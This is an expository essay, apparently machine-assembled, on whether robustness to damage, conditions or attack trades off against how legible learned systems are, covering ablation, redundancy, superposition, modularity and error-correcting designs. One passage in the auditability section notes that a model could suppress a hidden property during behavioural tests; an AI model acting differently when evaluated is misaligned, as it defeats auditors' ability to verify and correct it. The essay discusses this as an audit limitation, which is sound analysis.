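# Is There a Trade-off Between Robustness and Legibility in Learned Systems?

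## What robustness and legibility mean and how they are measured

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when something changes inside or around it. Legibility is how easily a person can find out, and state correctly, how a system produces its behaviour. The two are often discussed together in the study of learned systems, whose structure comes from evolution or training rather than from a designer. Examples include living cells, neural networks, and the circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip in the 1990s to distinguish two tones. Many learned systems survive the loss of parts, and many are hard to understand. One common argument is that spare parts explain both facts, because they keep a system running but make it harder to tell what each part does. However, "robustness" and "legibility" each cover several properties, which need not increase or decrease together.

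### How evolution and training find solutions

An organism's genome is the inherited description from which it develops. In evolution, copies of the genome pick up random changes, or mutations, and variants whose carriers leave more offspring become more common. Engineers apply the same process to computer programs and circuit descriptions, with a score on some task in place of survival. Many mutations are neutral, meaning that they change the genome, program or circuit description but not its measured performance. Neutral mutations accumulate by chance. *Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012) explains that biologists care about them because a population can spread far through equally good variants and find new behaviour at the edges of that set.

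A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and runs the network on examples. A loss function expresses the error on those examples as a single number. The training program then computes the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew a little, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction to the gradient. Each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. After many steps the loss is low, without anyone having chosen the individual weights.

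### Three kinds of robustness

*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) treats robustness as a relation with four parts: a target T that should stay stable, a modifier M that changes, the range D of changes, and the tolerance α, or how far the target may move. T is robust to M over D with tolerance α if d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D. Here do(M = m) means setting M to the value m, and d is the distance between the target with and without that change. Calling a system robust tells the reader very little unless all four parts are specified. If the target is always the system's performance, three choices of modifier give three kinds of robustness, which the coin slot of a vending machine can illustrate.

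Damage robustness means keeping function when internal parts are removed, broken or mutated. The coin slot is robust in this sense if it still sorts coins after one of its sensors fails. A standard measure is the fraction of random mutations that are neutral. Schulte and colleagues deleted, copied and swapped pieces of code at random in 22 programs and reran each program's own tests. On average 36.8% of the mutants still passed, and no program scored below 21.2%. The figure depends on the tests, since a mutation may break something that no test exercises, but the team found only a limited relation between the scores and test coverage. *Genotype networks in metabolic reaction spaces* (Samal, Matias Rodrigues and colleagues, 2010) applies the same idea to metabolism, measuring the fraction of a cell's chemical reactions that it can lose, one at a time, and still grow in a given environment.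 In their simulations the average was about 0.15 for networks of 300 reactions and rose with network size.

A system has condition robustness if it keeps working when its environment, its hardware or the kind of input it receives changes. A coin slot with this property works in both frost and summer heat. Testers measure condition robustness by recording performance at many points across an operating range and reporting either the worst result or the drop from normal conditions. In an example from Freiesleben and Grote, an auditor would compare how accurately a model detects COVID-19 in images from different X-ray machines. They also cite a system that had matched certified specialists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease but, in a field study in Thailand, could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.

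Adversarial robustness means continuing to function when someone slightly alters the inputs to cause an error. The coin slot needs it to reject a washer filed down to the size of a coin. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses the term "adversarial example" for an input that stays close to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. The usual measure is extra loss under attack, the largest value of L(x + δ) − L(x) over all alterations δ below some size limit. Because an attacker looks for weak points, a good record across ordinary conditions is poor evidence of adversarial robustness. Testing with a weak attack also makes the system look more robust than it is, because the attack misses the worst δ. Adversarial training is meant to increase this kind of robustness by including such altered inputs in the training data.

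### What is inside a neural network

Each unit, or neuron, in a network computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers it receives. The network's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations change with the input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French", usually as a direction in its activations. The activations of a layer with m neurons form a point h in m-dimensional space. In the simplest model, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d, where fᵢ is the strength of the i-th of d features and wᵢ is its direction.

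Superposition occurs when the number of features d exceeds the number of dimensions m. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. A value of +1 means that the first feature is present, and −1 means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and h is 0, as it is when both are absent. If each feature appears independently with probability p, both appear with probability p², which is tiny for rare features. Three features can share a plane if their directions lie 120° apart. A reading along one feature's direction then picks up −½ times each of the other features, and setting negative values to zero removes this interference if only one feature is active. Superposition makes the network harder for a person to read because a single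 neuron responds to several unrelated features.

To undo this overlap, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. These features are estimates. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a good score does not establish that the original network uses those features.

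In a neural network, a circuit is the subset of parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. Its faithfulness is the share of the behaviour it reproduces when the rest of the network is disabled.

Researchers find circuits mostly by ablation, which means removing or silencing a part and inferring its function from what goes wrong. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toward Transparent AI* that if one neuron is the only part of an image classifier that detects dogs, the classifier should get worse at recognizing dogs without it. Silencing can mean setting the activation to zero or to its average over ordinary inputs. Mueller (2024) describes a finer version in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. The experimenter runs a language model on "The manager", replaces one activation with its value from a run on "The managers", and checks whether the model's prediction shifts from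 "is" towards "are".

### Four measures of legibility

One measure of legibility is the size of the circuit that performs a task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set loss and counted its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its parts. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well. The circuit that closes a quotation with the right kind of mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy, since a small circuit can still be hard to understand.

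A system can also be legible because it divides into parts with nameable roles. In the quotation circuit, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. At a larger scale, the corresponding property is modularity, a division into groups of parts with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Making a network smaller can fail to make the roles of its parts clearer. Pruning removes weights or units from a trained network, usually the least influential ones, and Räuker and colleagues cite an experiment in which it left individual neurons no easier to interpret.

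Under a stricter test, a system is legible if a standard abstraction predicts its behaviour in cases that nobody used to develop the abstraction. An abstraction is a description that leaves out detail, such as a logic diagram that treats the voltages in a chip as ones and zeros. Gao and colleagues found that one of their models determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and comparing the average with a threshold. Because the average shrinks as the text grows, they predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did.

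The last measure is how often ablating a part reveals its role, scored as the share of parts whose removal causes a specific fault that a person can describe. Spare parts affect this measure more than the other three, because removing a part may cause no fault if a spare takes over its job.

### Legibility and auditability

Auditability is whether an outsider can check a specific claim about a system, without necessarily understanding all of it. (*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses the word more broadly, to cover all the features of a system and its surrounding processes that make audits possible.) For example, an accountant who doesn't know how a bank's software works can still confirm that every payment above some limit had two signatures. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) does not include understanding the mechanism in its list of requirements for such a check, which are a policy,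 a scope, a decision rule and a set of records with known writers, all settled before the check begins, and access to those records.

A system probably has to be legible for auditors to verify some claims about it. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that behavioural tests cannot verify that a model lacks a hidden property, because a model that suppresses the property during the test can produce the same results as a model without it. Legibility does not guarantee auditability, however, since the owner of a fully legible system may refuse to let anyone inspect it.

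### Why losing a part may do no harm

A part can be dispensable because it has a duplicate, because something different takes over, or because it did nothing in the first place. Redundancy means that several parts of the same kind do the same job. Biologists use "degeneracy" for structurally different parts that can do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, illustrates redundancy with a twin-engine boat and degeneracy with sails and oars. Researchers call it self-repair when other parts of a neural network partly compensate for an ablated one.

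A boat with three fittings, A, B and C, makes a convenient toy system. The only test is whether it reaches harbour, and the fittings come in three arrangements:

- Twin motors: A and B are identical motors and C is a flag. The boat moves if A or B works.
- Motor and sail: A is a motor, B a mast and C a sail. The boat moves if A works, or if B and C both do.
- Dead motor: A is a motor that never ran, while B and C are working motors. The boat moves if B or C works.

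| Fittings removed | Twin motors | Motor and sail | Dead motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | arrives | arrives | arrives |
| B | arrives | arrives | arrives |
| C | arrives | arrives | arrives |
| A and B | fails | fails | arrives |
| A and C | arrives | fails | arrives |
| B and C | arrives | arrives | fails |

Single ablation has the same result in all nine cases, and an experimenter who stopped there would conclude that none of the boats needs any of its parts. Removing parts in pairs shows how the boats differ. B can do A's job on the twin-motor boat, B and C together can do it on the sailing boat, and A has no job on the boat with the dead motor.

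Joint ablation shows how parts are connected but not what kind of parts they are. If a pair of oars replaced motor B on the twin-motor boat, that column of the table would not change. Contaminated fuel would reveal the difference, because it would stop two motors but not the oars. Whether removing a part has an effect also depends on the test conditions. According to *Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction via Physiologic Protein Interaction Networks*, yeast can lose any one of about 80% of its genes without harm in several environments, but nearly every gene was needed for the best growth in at least one of many stressful conditions.

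Larger systems require far more tests, since a thousand parts form 499,500 pairs, even before counting triples. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines ablation with its reverse, which starts with the parts disabled and restores them one at a time. Restoration reveals parts that can each do the job alone, such as the boat's twin motors, but misses parts that work only together, such as the mast and the sail. Redundancy is also less clear-cut in real networks than in the boat. Mueller notes that when several components push towards the same output, their effects often add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

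The toy system also shows that the result can depend heavily on the choice of measure. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest fully faithful circuit keeps only one of any set of interchangeable inputs. Adding a second motor therefore does not reduce legibility as measured by circuit size, because the smallest working mechanism is still one motor. It does greatly reduce legibility as measured by ablation, because removing either motor alone no longer shows what that motor does. This second result is nearly a tautology, since damage robustness and legibility are both being scored by the same experiment, removing one component at a time.

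### The question

Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a NIST presentation, lists explainability and adversarial robustness among the attributes of an AI system that nobody can maximise at the same time. This is one of twelve possible pairings between three kinds of robustness and four measures of legibility, and the slides give no experiment to support it. A fair test of whether raising one kind of robustness lowers one kind of legibility has to compare systems that do the task equally well, since a more capable system may be both more robust and more complicated because it does more. The test also has to vary robustness and measure the change in legibility, because two systems found by different searches may differ in both for unrelated reasons.

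## The view that redundancy makes systems both robust and opaque

If redundant components make learned systems both robust to damage and hard to understand, adding more of them increases that robustness but reduces legibility. The main argument for this view is about ablation, with further support from coding theory and the study of industrial accidents.

### The argument from necessity

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

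1. A damage-robust system has no single necessary part, because it keeps working whichever part it loses.
2. People learn what a part does mainly by finding out what fails without it.
3. Therefore, the more damage-robust a system is, the less people learn by removing its parts.

In engineering, a k-of-n system has n parts and works as long as any k of them do. An aircraft that can fly on any two of its four engines is a 2-of-4 system. Such a system runs as before until at least n − k + 1 parts are removed, which for the aircraft means three engines. Someone who stopped only one or two engines at a time would never find out that the engines keep the plane in the air.

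The number of combinations to test rises quickly as experimenters remove more components at once. GPT-2 Small, a language model from OpenAI, has 144 attention heads, components that move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Suppose that several heads can each do some job alone, and that each fails independently one time in ten. The job then fails only if all of them fail together. An experimenter who does not know which heads they are would have to search through sets of that size, and removing only one of those sets would reveal the whole group.

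| Heads that can each do the job | Chance that all of them fail | Sets of that size among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 144 |
| 2 | 1% | 10,296 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 487,344 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 17,178,876 |

Each extra head cuts the chance of failure tenfold and multiplies the number of sets by 35 to 72. At one test per second, testing all the pairs takes less than three hours, all the triples more than five days, and all the sets of four more than six months.

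Trained networks contain something like k-of-n redundancy. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) studied ResNet50, an image classifier with 2,048 neurons in the layer just before its output. They picked 20% of those neurons at random and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses weighted sums of activations, to sort small images into ten classes. The probe's accuracy was within 5% of the accuracy of a probe trained on the whole layer. Different random picks gave nearly the same result, so no particular neurons were essential.

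The value of k depends on the task. Nanda and colleagues could discard 90% of the neurons and keep at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy on the ten-class task, but they could discard only 20% when the task was to identify 102 kinds of flower. Discarding neurons also widened the differences in accuracy between classes, so a neuron that is spare on average may not be spare for every class. A more basic limit is that the team trained a new probe for each subset of neurons. The experiment therefore shows that the remaining neurons still carry the information, but not that the network's own output layer would keep working without the others.

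### Codes that spread information over many units

Redundancy can also make individual units harder to interpret, even before any are removed. Suppose a layer has to carry two numbers, a and b, and survive the loss of any one neuron. Copying each number takes four neurons, which hold a, a, b and b. Three neurons are enough if they hold a + b, a + 2b and a + 3b, because any two of these sums determine a and b. The three-neuron version protects equally well against a single loss, but none of its neurons holds a or b alone. Researchers call neurons that mix features polysemantic.

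In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) develop this idea for networks trained with dropout, which silences a random fraction D of a layer's neurons at each training step. If a layer can carry an amount of information C, a code without redundancy loses a fraction D of its remaining information at every dropout layer and keeps about C(1 − D)^N after N layers. A suitable redundant code can carry about C(1 − D) through all N layers. With D = 0.2 and ten layers, the first code keeps about 11% of C and the second keeps 80%, so noise during training favors redundancy.

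To see whether training produces such codes, Marshall and Kirchner trained networks to compress and reconstruct images under different amounts of dropout. Higher dropout generally concentrated the variation in each layer's activations in fewer directions, which means the neurons repeated one another more. Marshall and Kirchner conclude that moderate noise spreads each input's representation over many neurons and discourages neurons with a single meaning, but they did not test how well people could interpret the neurons in these networks.

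The same experiments give some reason to doubt that the whole layer becomes less legible. As dropout increased, random weighted sums of a layer's activations accounted for more of the variation in the input. A redundant layer may therefore be easier to read as a whole even if its individual neurons are harder to read, a possibility that Marshall and Kirchner leave open. They also compared single neurons with random sums in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, by having one language model write explanations and another use them to predict activations. The explanations of single neurons were least accurate about two-thirds of the way through the network, but explanations of random sums did well in the layers where the single-neuron ones did badly.

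Their supplement goes further, suggesting that the least redundant codes are the hardest to decode. It describes a network that receives a prime p, a suitable base g and a number x, and outputs the remainder when gˣ is divided by p. If the final layer keeps only the answer, recovering x from it means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible for well-chosen large primes. Extra information in the layer could reveal x. But recovering a network's input is different from understanding how the network works. Someone who is told that this network computes a power and takes a remainder understands it well, even if they can't run the calculation backwards.

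Polysemantic neurons also have a cause that is almost the opposite of redundancy. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies how the loss function itself can favour them. It analyses the fraction of a dimension given to each feature, which it calls the feature's "capacity" and which falls below one in superposition.

Superposition uses fewer neurons than there are features, whereas redundancy uses more neurons than the features need. Both produce mixed neurons, so finding mixed neurons in a network is not evidence that redundancy made the network hard to read.

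### Backups that hide faults

Safety researchers reached a similar view by studying accidents in designed systems. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) describes the work of E. W. Hagen, an editor of *Nuclear Safety*, on common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several components together. Engineers had relied on redundant components as their main defence, but Hagen found that these components were also the main source of the failures. The proposed remedies added still more components. Perrow argues that failures in complex industrial systems can interact in ways that operators cannot see, or do not believe when they do see them.

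The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shows how a backup can hide a fault. According to an Ohio University *Book Review* of Perrow's work, the secondary cooling system's pumps stopped and two emergency pumps started, as the designers intended. Both pumped against valves left closed after maintenance two days earlier. An operator checked that the pumps were running but did not know that water was not getting through, partly because a repair tag covered one of the two warning lights. Eight minutes passed before anyone discovered the problem. The closed valves had not affected normal operation because the plant used them only in an emergency.

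In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) explicitly linked robustness to opacity. He wrote that many hazardous technologies were now largely proof against single failures, but that the elaborate layers of defence that protect a system also make it "opaque to those who control it". Faults that he called latent failures can go unnoticed in such a system for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger. Reason compared them to dormant pathogens in the body, but he said the comparison was far from a workable theory and would be of little use if investigators could identify latent failures only after an accident.

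His later book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, pictures the defences as slices of cheese with holes. An accident happens when the holes line up. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a review from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, uses this model to explain why checking each barrier separately is not enough. For example, a power cut may disable several barriers at once, and poor maintenance may have already disabled the backup supply.

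With such dependencies, adding more spares of the same kind eventually makes a system harder to investigate but barely more robust. In the table of attention heads, suppose that a common cause disables every head in the group one time in a hundred. Adding a third head then lowers the chance of failure from about 2% to 1.1%, and adding a fourth lowers it only to about 1.0%. The number of sets to test still grows from thousands to millions.

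Accident research supports a slightly different claim from the argument about ablation, however. Engineers at Three Mile Island had drawings and knew what the valves were for, but the operators did not know the valves' current state. Their problem has the same structure as the problem with ablation, because a system that needs only k of its n parts behaves the same when up to n − k of them are missing or broken. But better instruments can solve the operators' problem without removing any spares. Defences can even help people learn about a system. SINTEF points out that an unintended shutdown gives operators practice and shows whether rarely used equipment works.

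Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that redundancy adds complexity and can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they object that Perrow treats redundancy as the only way to make a system safer. Designers can also remove hazards, simplify the system or loosen the connections between its parts, as air traffic control does by dividing the sky into sectors with limited contact between them. If these methods work, the trade-off applies to redundancy and not to safety in general.

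### Where the argument holds

The premise that no single part is necessary is close to a definition of complete damage robustness, but most real systems are only partly robust. In tests by Schulte and colleagues, for example, about 63% of mutated programs failed, and an investigator could learn something from each failure. The argument therefore applies only to the parts of a system that have spares.

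This view does not apply to condition robustness or adversarial robustness, which concern changes outside the system's parts. A coin slot with one excellent sensor could work in frost and summer heat and reject every filed-down washer, yet fail completely when the sensor breaks. Removing the sensor would immediately show what it does. Any link between these kinds of robustness and redundancy has to be shown by experiment. Nanda and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet50 was more redundant than an ordinary one, and that a random 10% of its neurons represented images in much the same way as the full layer. This comparison of two training methods does not show that adversarial robustness requires redundancy.

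More redundancy does not always help a system deal with new inputs. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) defines redundancy as how much a system's units statistically depend on one another. In the paper's experiments, networks trained to fill in hidden parts of their input performed best on new data at an intermediate level of redundancy.

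The premise about how people learn what parts do is weaker, because removing small sets of parts from an intact system is only one way to study it. An experimenter can instead remove parts one after another, putting a part back only if the system fails without it. If removing a part never helps the system, one pass through all the parts leaves a set in which every part is necessary. On the boat with a motor, a mast and a sail, someone who removes the motor first finds that the boat then needs both the mast and the sail. For three interchangeable heads in GPT-2 Small, a pass of 144 tests isolates one of them. Removing that head for good and repeating the process finds the other two, for a total of about 430 tests instead of the 487,344 needed to test every set of three.

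This shortcut can mislead researchers when they apply it to neural networks, because disabling most of the heads may give the rest inputs unlike any they received in training. A head that seems necessary in the stripped-down network may do little in the intact one. Researchers can also study a network without removing anything, by recording when its neurons are active or tracing its weights. Gao and colleagues identified the roles of neurons in their quotation circuit this way.

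A defender of the trade-off can reply that ablation matters more than these other methods because it tests whether the network actually uses a part. A neuron may be active whenever a dog appears in an image and still have no influence on the classifier's answer. Recording its activity can only suggest a role, which removing the neuron can then test. Redundancy makes that test less conclusive, because the answer may stay the same even when the removed neuron had a role. This reply supports the modest claim that redundancy makes explanations harder to confirm. It does not establish that redundant systems are impossible to explain. For example, a designer who builds in three identical computers and a majority vote knows what each computer does.

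### What the view predicts

Measuring legibility by single ablation would make the result nearly a tautology, so a useful test needs the other measures. If redundancy makes systems opaque in a broader sense, training that increases damage robustness should also produce larger circuits, parts whose roles are harder to name, or abstractions that predict new behaviour less well, when the systems compared do a task equally well. If damage robustness rose while all of these measures stayed the same or improved, the view would hold only for single ablation.

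The view also predicts that removing redundant parts should make the remaining parts easier to interpret, and that ablating parts together should reveal roles that ablating them one at a time does not. Räuker and colleagues cite an experiment in which pruning did not make neurons easier to interpret. This counts somewhat against the first prediction, although a pruned network may still contain redundancy.

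Fragile systems provide another test of this view. If redundant parts are the main source of opacity, a system that fails when it loses almost any part should be relatively easy to explain. A fragile system that was hard to explain would show that opacity can have another source, and many of them would make redundancy a poor general explanation. Evidence about systems that tolerate heat, new hardware or hostile inputs cannot test the view unless someone has also measured how well those systems work after losing parts.

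## The view that robust systems are easier to understand

The opposite view is that robustness and legibility increase together, because the structures that help a system tolerate disturbance also make it easier to describe. Most electronic equipment seems to fit this view. For example, a computer works in both a cold car and a warm office, and an engineer can explain it from its logic diagram. The three arguments for this view concern physical detail, modules and documented spares, and they involve different kinds of robustness.

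### Working in many conditions

A circuit that has to work on only one chip at one temperature can depend on a current that happens to leak between two of that chip's wires. Any explanation of the circuit then has to include the leak. If a circuit works on a thousand chips that leak in different places, no particular leak can be essential, so an explanation can leave them all out and be shorter while covering more conditions. This argument links condition robustness to one measure of legibility, namely whether an abstraction predicts behaviour in new cases.

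Digital electronics is the standard example. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) starts with a system that is not robust. It represents the brightness of each point in a picture as a voltage between 0 and 1, and passes the voltages through a chain of blocks that copy or invert them. With an even number of inverters, the picture should come out unchanged, but every block adds a small error. Later blocks cannot correct the error because a slightly wrong voltage is also valid for a slightly different picture. The errors accumulate, and predicting the output would require a theory of each block's imperfections.

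Digital designers represent 0 with one range of voltages and 1 with another, and leave a gap between them. They also set stricter limits for outputs than for inputs. In one of the course's examples, a gate (a component that computes a simple logical function) outputs at most 0.5 volts for a 0 and at least 3.5 volts for a 1. It treats any input up to 1 volt as a 0 and any input of at least 3 volts as a 1. Half a volt of noise on the wire between two gates therefore doesn't change the bit the second gate receives, and that gate's output is again within the stricter limits.

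To restore voltages in this way, a gate has to saturate, meaning its output barely changes while the input stays well inside either range. Between the ranges, the output must change steeply. In the example, valid inputs for 0 and 1 can be as little as 2 volts apart, but the outputs must be at least 3 volts apart, so the output has to change at least 1.5 times as much as the input on average.

Timing rules let designers ignore another kind of detail. Gates respond at slightly different speeds, so signals may change several times before they settle. In the designs described in MIT OpenCourseWare's (2017) notes on timing, every memory element stores its input at the tick of a single clock. Each input must be steady for a short time before and after the tick. Designers make the interval between ticks longer than the time signals take to travel the slowest path plus the time inputs must be steady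 before the next tick. The order in which signals change between ticks then hardly matters.

These rules make circuits both tolerant of variation and easy to understand. Differences in temperature, supply voltage and manufacturing do not affect the result if they stay within the margins, so a truth table can describe a gate's behavior without reference to its physics. Agarwal and Lang (2007) write in *Circuits and Electronics* that logic designers "do not have to care about what is inside a gate". The table for a gate with three inputs has only eight rows. If the gates form no loops, anyone can work out the table for a large circuit from the tables for its gates.

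The table is reliable only for inputs within the tolerance. An input between 1 and 3 volts may produce any output. The rules also don't protect against damage, since a single gate whose output is stuck at 0 can ruin a calculation.

The general argument also has a gap, because a system can cope with several conditions by having a separate mechanism for each. A coin slot with one mechanism for frost and another for summer heat would be robust to both, but it would take longer to describe. The argument works only if the conditions are too varied for the system to treat each as a special case.

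*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves a result of this kind for an agent whose environment changes, for example because some variable takes a new range of values. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible performance. An agent that keeps its regret low across a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, which describes what influences what. For an optimal agent, the model is exact. The proof also gives a way to recover the model from the agent's choices under different changes, so an outsider could find out what the agent has learned without looking inside it. However, the theorem does not imply that the agent's internal mechanism is readable, and a causal model of a complicated environment may itself be very long.

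### Modules and the two watchmakers

A ship with watertight compartments can survive a hole in one of them, and an engineer can inspect it one compartment at a time. If other modular systems are similar, modularity should make them both more robust to damage and more legible, as measured by whether their parts have roles that can be named.

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) argued for modular structure with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches with about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora first builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, and ten larger units into a watch. He has to complete 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies, but an interruption destroys only the one he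 is working on.

Simon supposed a 1% chance of interruption for each part added. Tempus then finishes a watch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 times in a million attempts, whereas Hora finishes an assembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine times in ten.

| | Tempus | Hora |
|---|---|---|
| Assemblies per watch | 1 | 111 |
| Parts per assembly | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of finishing an assembly without interruption | about 0.0044% | about 90% |
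| Work lost per interruption, by Simon's estimate | 100 parts | 5 parts |
| Average number of parts added per finished watch, by exact calculation | about 2.3 million | about 1,170 |

Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. The exact figure is closer to 2,000, which is still a large advantage for Hora. Simon's estimate is too high because it assumes that Hora adds only five parts per attempt, when most attempts succeed and use all ten.

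But the story concerns interruptions during assembly, not damage during use. If every part is necessary, a finished watch by either Hora or Tempus stops when one gear breaks. Hora's might be easier to repair, because someone could replace a whole subassembly, but that is a separate advantage. Simon himself concluded that complex forms evolve much faster when they can be built from stable intermediate forms, and that this explains why so many natural systems consist of parts within parts. The story is therefore a reason to expect evolution to produce modular systems, but not to expect those systems to survive damage.

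Simon's account of "nearly decomposable" systems is more relevant to damage. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room become almost equal within hours, but the rooms take days to even out. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures. The walls that make this short description possible also slow the spread of a burst of heat from one room to the others.

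Modularity limits how far damage spreads, but damage can still eventually pass from one module to another, as heat passes through walls. And a system can survive the loss of a module only if the rest of the system can manage without it. The heart, for example, is a well-defined module, but losing it is fatal.

Simon also wrote that complex systems without such a hierarchy might largely "escape our observation and our understanding". He left open how far people understand the world because it is hierarchic, and how far it looks hierarchic because they miss the systems that are not. Such a selection bias could also affect evidence for a link between robustness and legibility, since modular systems are probably overrepresented among the robust systems that people understand well.

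### Redundancy that a designer has documented

An investigator does not need ablation to find spare parts if the designer has identified them. A description of three identical computers only needs to describe one and state that there are three.

Simon used a square of 64 letters to show how repetition shortens a description. The square is built from a few blocks that recur in a regular pattern, so he could describe it with 35 symbols. Anyone who knows the pattern can also restore a smudged letter from another copy of its block. A square of 64 unrelated letters would have no shorter description and no way to recover a lost letter.

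In triple modular redundancy, three identical units do the same calculation and a voter outputs the majority answer. If each unit works with probability R, units fail independently, and the voter never fails, then all three units work with probability R³ and exactly two work with probability 3R²(1 − R). The system works in either case, so its reliability is the sum, 3R² − 2R³. When R is 0.95, this is about 0.993, so the chance of failure falls from 1 in 20 for a single unit to about 1 in 138 for the system.

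The formula also shows when voting lowers reliability. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, considered a computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure, which gives it a reliability of 0.37. Tripling the whole machine would lower this to 0.31, because voting helps only if R is above 0.5. But they calculated that dividing the computer into 67 modules, and tripling each module and its voters, would raise the reliability to 0.95. The redundant computer would be 3.2 times the size of the original. In this design, modularity makes the redundancy effective and also gives investigators smaller units to examine.

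Voting can also make faults easier to find. According to lecture notes from Florida State University, a disagreement between two units reveals an error but not which unit made it, whereas with three units, the one that disagrees with the other two is probably at fault. An engineer who disables one unit sees no change in the system's output but can see the disagreement at the voter. Correlated failures are an exception, because two units that fail in the same way outvote the one that works.

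A more basic difficulty is that voters are also unreliable. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952 lectures, published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from components that each have some probability ε of making an error at each step. A machine with a single output wire can be no more reliable than its last component, so he replaced each wire with a bundle of N wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are active and "no" if at most 7% are. Anything in between is a malfunction.

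Each calculation adds some errors to the bundle, so von Neumann followed it with a "restoring organ". In one version, each component outputs the majority value of three wires. If a fraction α of the incoming wires are active, about 3α² − 2α³ of the outgoing ones will be. A bundle with 90% of its wires active goes to 97.2% and, after a second pass, to 99.8%, while one with 10% goes to 2.8% and then to 0.2%. The organ restores a bundle much as a saturating gate restores a voltage. A fixed but random-looking permutation must shuffle the wires between stages to keep the errors independent.

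Von Neumann calculated that a version of this design built from a different basic component could work only if ε was below about 1.07%. With ε at 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires would malfunction in about 2.7% of operations, but a bundle of 10,000 would malfunction less than once in a billion operations. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He concluded that this was impractical with the technology of the time.

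The machine would be easy to understand for someone who knew how it was designed. The designer first draws a network as if its components were perfect, then replaces every wire with a bundle of wires and every component with a bundled version. A reader who knows this rule can reverse it, ignore the shuffled wiring, and recover the original diagram. Without the rule, the reader would face tens of thousands of times as many components with apparently random wiring. The machine would be equally robust either way, so its legibility depends partly on whether a record of the design exists.

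Error-correcting codes provide similar protection for stored data with fewer spares. A Hamming code protects four bits of data by adding three check bits. The check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4, and the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Each check bit makes the number of ones even in one group of positions:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

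If the bit in position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail but check 1 passes, and adding 2 and 4 gives the position of the error. The pattern of failed checks identifies any single flipped bit in this way, but if two bits flip, this version of the code gives the wrong position. The code uses seven bits, while keeping three copies of the data would take twelve. According to an entry from the Swiss university EPFL, satellites often use triple redundancy for their systems but usually protect their memory with a Hamming code.

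### Whether learning finds such solutions

The main objection is that people designed all these systems, and a search that rewards only performance may produce nothing like them. Von Neumann doubted that brains used his method. He thought his bundled systems "follow too slavishly a fixed plan of construction", whereas the nervous system seemed more flexible and mixed digital with analog processes. *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* adds that he was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect to find in real brains.

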